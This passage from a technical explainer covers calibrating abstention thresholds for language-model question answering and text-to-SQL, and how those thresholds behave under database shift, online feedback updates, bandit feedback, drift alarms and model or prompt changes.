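Liu and colleagues tested a threshold on new databases directly. Besides splitting Spider-Realistic by question, they set the threshold on 9 of its 19 databases and measured the overall error rate on the other 10. With a 10% target and single-database labels, the average rates for the four models were 8.9%, 9.7%, 10.4% and 11.0%, compared with 9.5% to 10.0% when they split by question. (The experts' verdicts gave much higher rates even with the split by question.)

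The confidence score helps explain this good result. It was the share of 50 queries that returned the same result, so the researchers didn't have to fit it to any database. Averaging over 200 random splits also helps, because each database is sometimes in the calibration half and sometimes in the test half, and differences between databases largely cancel out. A real database owner has only one split. If error rates varied between databases with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the average error rates of a random 9 databases and the remaining 10 would typically differ by nearly four points. Liu and colleagues call the exercise a stress test and claim no guarantee for unseen databases.

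#### Trained scores that did not

Richardson examined whether the score itself transfers by training verifiers on seven BIRD databases and testing them on the eighth, holding out each database in turn.

| Verifier | AUROC, known databases | AUROC, new databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on simple features | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.766 | 0.659 |
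| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o, no training | | 0.710 |

The fall of about 11 to 14 points may overstate the loss. The figures for new databases are averages of eight separate AUROCs. GPT-4o, which was not trained on these databases, scored 0.770 when Richardson pooled all the questions and 0.710 when Richardson averaged by database. Pooling raises an AUROC if the score also separates easy databases from hard ones. The study doesn't state whether the first column is pooled. If it is, part of each fall comes from the switch from pooling to averaging.

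GPT-4o still beat the fine-tuned verifiers on every new database, and nothing Richardson tried closed the gap. A larger Qwen model scored higher only on known databases. Adding Spider's databases to the training data didn't help, nor did training on a stronger model's explanations. The trained verifiers probably learned patterns specific to certain schemas. A general-purpose model seems to rely less on such patterns, since removing the schema from GPT-4o-mini's prompt hardly changed its AUROC.

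An owner with one fixed database can benefit from this. On known databases, with a target error rate of 20% among answers, the simple classifier answered 21% of questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The classifier also judged each query without calling a language model.

#### Harder datasets

The worst results come from Kotte, who set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The models that found names went from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and the models that answered questions went from trivia to questions people had typed into Google. The error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing.

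These were much larger changes than a move between Spider databases. The base risk on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so at least a third of the questions had to go unanswered even with a perfect score. The old thresholds often withheld far fewer answers than that. One 3-billion-parameter model had a base risk of 53% on the social media posts and an error rate of 52% among the answers it gave.

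However, the 14 failures don't measure how often a valid certificate breaks. In Kotte's main results, no threshold for finding names or answering questions met a 10% target even on its own dataset, so a valid procedure would have abstained on everything before the data changed.

Smaller changes did less damage. When Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common, the share of tests that exceeded the target rose from 8% to 56%. The size of the change and the base risk on the new questions seem to matter more than whether the database is new. An owner can estimate that base risk from a modest labelled sample before relying on an old threshold.

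### Updating the threshold from feedback

A system that learns whether its answers were right can adjust as it goes. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes prediction sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. The equivalent for abstention moves the threshold λ after each question:

λ(next) = λ + γ(*e* − α),

where *e* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01 and a 10% target, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009 and anything else lowers it by 0.001.

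Adding up the steps over *T* questions gives

overall error rate = α + (final threshold − initial threshold)/(γ*T*).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because the system then abstains and the threshold starts to fall. The overall error rate can therefore exceed the target by at most about ten percentage points after 1,000 questions and one point after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of questions, exchangeable or not.

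The rule controls the long-run average error rate over all questions, and abstentions still count as no error. Suppose that every answer the system generates for a new database is wrong and has the same confidence. The threshold rises until the system abstains, then falls over nine abstentions until the system gives another wrong answer. The overall error rate settles at exactly 10%, even though every answer this database's users receive is wrong.

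#### The labels that abstention hides

Measuring the overall error rate requires labels only for the answers the system gives, since an abstention is never an error. Checking whether a lower threshold would be safe also requires labels for the answers it withheld, which users never see. After a run of hard questions, a cautious system could therefore keep abstaining long after the questions have become easy again. The update rule avoids this only by gradually lowering the threshold until an error occurs.

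Sending a random sample of withheld answers to an analyst is safer. If the analyst checks one in 20, each label represents 20 withheld answers. When a person takes over a question after the model abstains, their work may supply the label without a separate check.

Kotte tries to prove that feedback only on answered questions is not enough to control the error rate among answers. If questions can change arbitrarily, an adversary can make the system's first answer wrong, which puts that error rate at 100%. But the same adversary would succeed even if the system also saw the labels for everything it had withheld, since no past label reveals whether the next answer is right. So under arbitrary change, no system can keep this error rate within a limit at all times, whatever feedback it gets.

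Kotte's alternative, a monitor that receives every label, has a guarantee about a different average, taken over all past questions that scored above a threshold, including those the system didn't answer. The monitor had no violations in the 16 transfer tests because it abstained on almost every question. It was useful on easier data, where it let one model answer 65% of the JSON extraction questions with no errors.

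Kotte also reports that adaptive conformal inference failed in 14 of the 16 tests, but this was probably not a fair test of the method. The published update has the opposite sign, so a wrong answer lowers the threshold and makes the system answer more. The results are consistent with this: in half of the tests, the adaptive system abstained on 10% of questions or fewer, although the base risk in each was at least 45%. The reported benefits of adaptation under gradual change are doubtful for the same reason.

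#### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) target the error rate among answers, using only users' reactions to the answers shown to them. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Here the options are 1,000 thresholds. For each question, their method, ExAUL, picks a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well. Abstentions count against a threshold, and wrong answers count much more.

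ExAUL can use one user reaction to update many thresholds. If the system gives an answer with a score of 0.7 and the user marks it wrong, ExAUL updates every threshold up to 0.7, because each would have led to the same mistake. If the system abstains, it learns only about the thresholds that would also have made it abstain. Because ExAUL chooses the threshold at random, it still tries lower ones occasionally, and users receive the wrong answers that result.

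The guarantee is that the error rate among answers approaches the target, or falls below it, as questions accumulate, provided the system keeps answering a fair share of them. This holds even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the system's earlier behaviour. But convergence is slow. With a 10% target, δ = 0.05 and 30,000 questions, the published formula allows an error rate of 17.5% if the system answers everything and about 24% if it answers half.

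Measured rates were better. In one test with GPT-5.4, the system received 60,000 questions drawn at random from two sets, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. With a 10% target, it was wrong on 7.0% of the questions it answered when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set, and on 13.8% when four-fifths did. Across all these tests, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on the harder questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the whole stream and not each dataset. As with the two databases, the error rate on one dataset can therefore exceed the target even when the overall rate meets it.

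In these tests, a language model supplied the feedback after comparing each answer with the reference. When checked, its judgments agreed with people's on about 92% of answers. Real database users often can't tell whether a result is right, and a thumbs up for a plausible wrong answer would lower the threshold.

#### An alarm for rising error rates

An owner may prefer to keep a calibrated threshold and watch for signs that it has stopped working. Kotte describes a test that needs labels only for the answers given. It resembles the betting method for certifying thresholds, but the bet is that the error rate is too high. The stake starts at 1. With a 10% target and a moderate bet, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 2.8 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.8. As long as every answer has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so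 the owner can treat 20 as an alarm.

If the error rate is 30% from the start, the alarm typically comes after about 20 to 25 checked answers. At 20%, it takes well over 100. A long run of right answers shrinks the stake almost to nothing, which would delay an alarm if the questions changed later. The owner should therefore restart the test regularly, although each restart carries another 5% chance of a false alarm.

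### A new model with an old threshold

Replacing the model breaks exchangeability even if the questions stay the same, because the calibration scores and labels describe the old model's answers. Even a better model can make the old threshold unsafe. In the racing example, the original model got 25% of questions wrong, and a threshold of eight matching attempts out of ten kept the overall error rate within 10%. Suppose a new model gives the same answer in all ten attempts on 95% of questions and gets 12% of those questions wrong. All of these answers pass the threshold, so the overall error rate is at least 11.4%.

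Changing the prompt can have the same effect. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt and then asked it to reason step by step. With the old threshold, the error rate among its answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, against a target of 10%. Recalibrating lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 67% to 36%. Switching to more formal wording made almost no difference, and the old threshold remained suitable. A developer could not have known from the prompts alone which change would require recalibration.

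The owner can usually keep the calibration questions and run the new model on them. A program can relabel database queries by comparing their results, but free-text answers need grading again. Reusing the questions fails if the new model was trained on them, a real risk with public benchmarks. An owner who tries several model versions on one calibration set and keeps whichever passes also needs to apply the same correction used when trying several scores.
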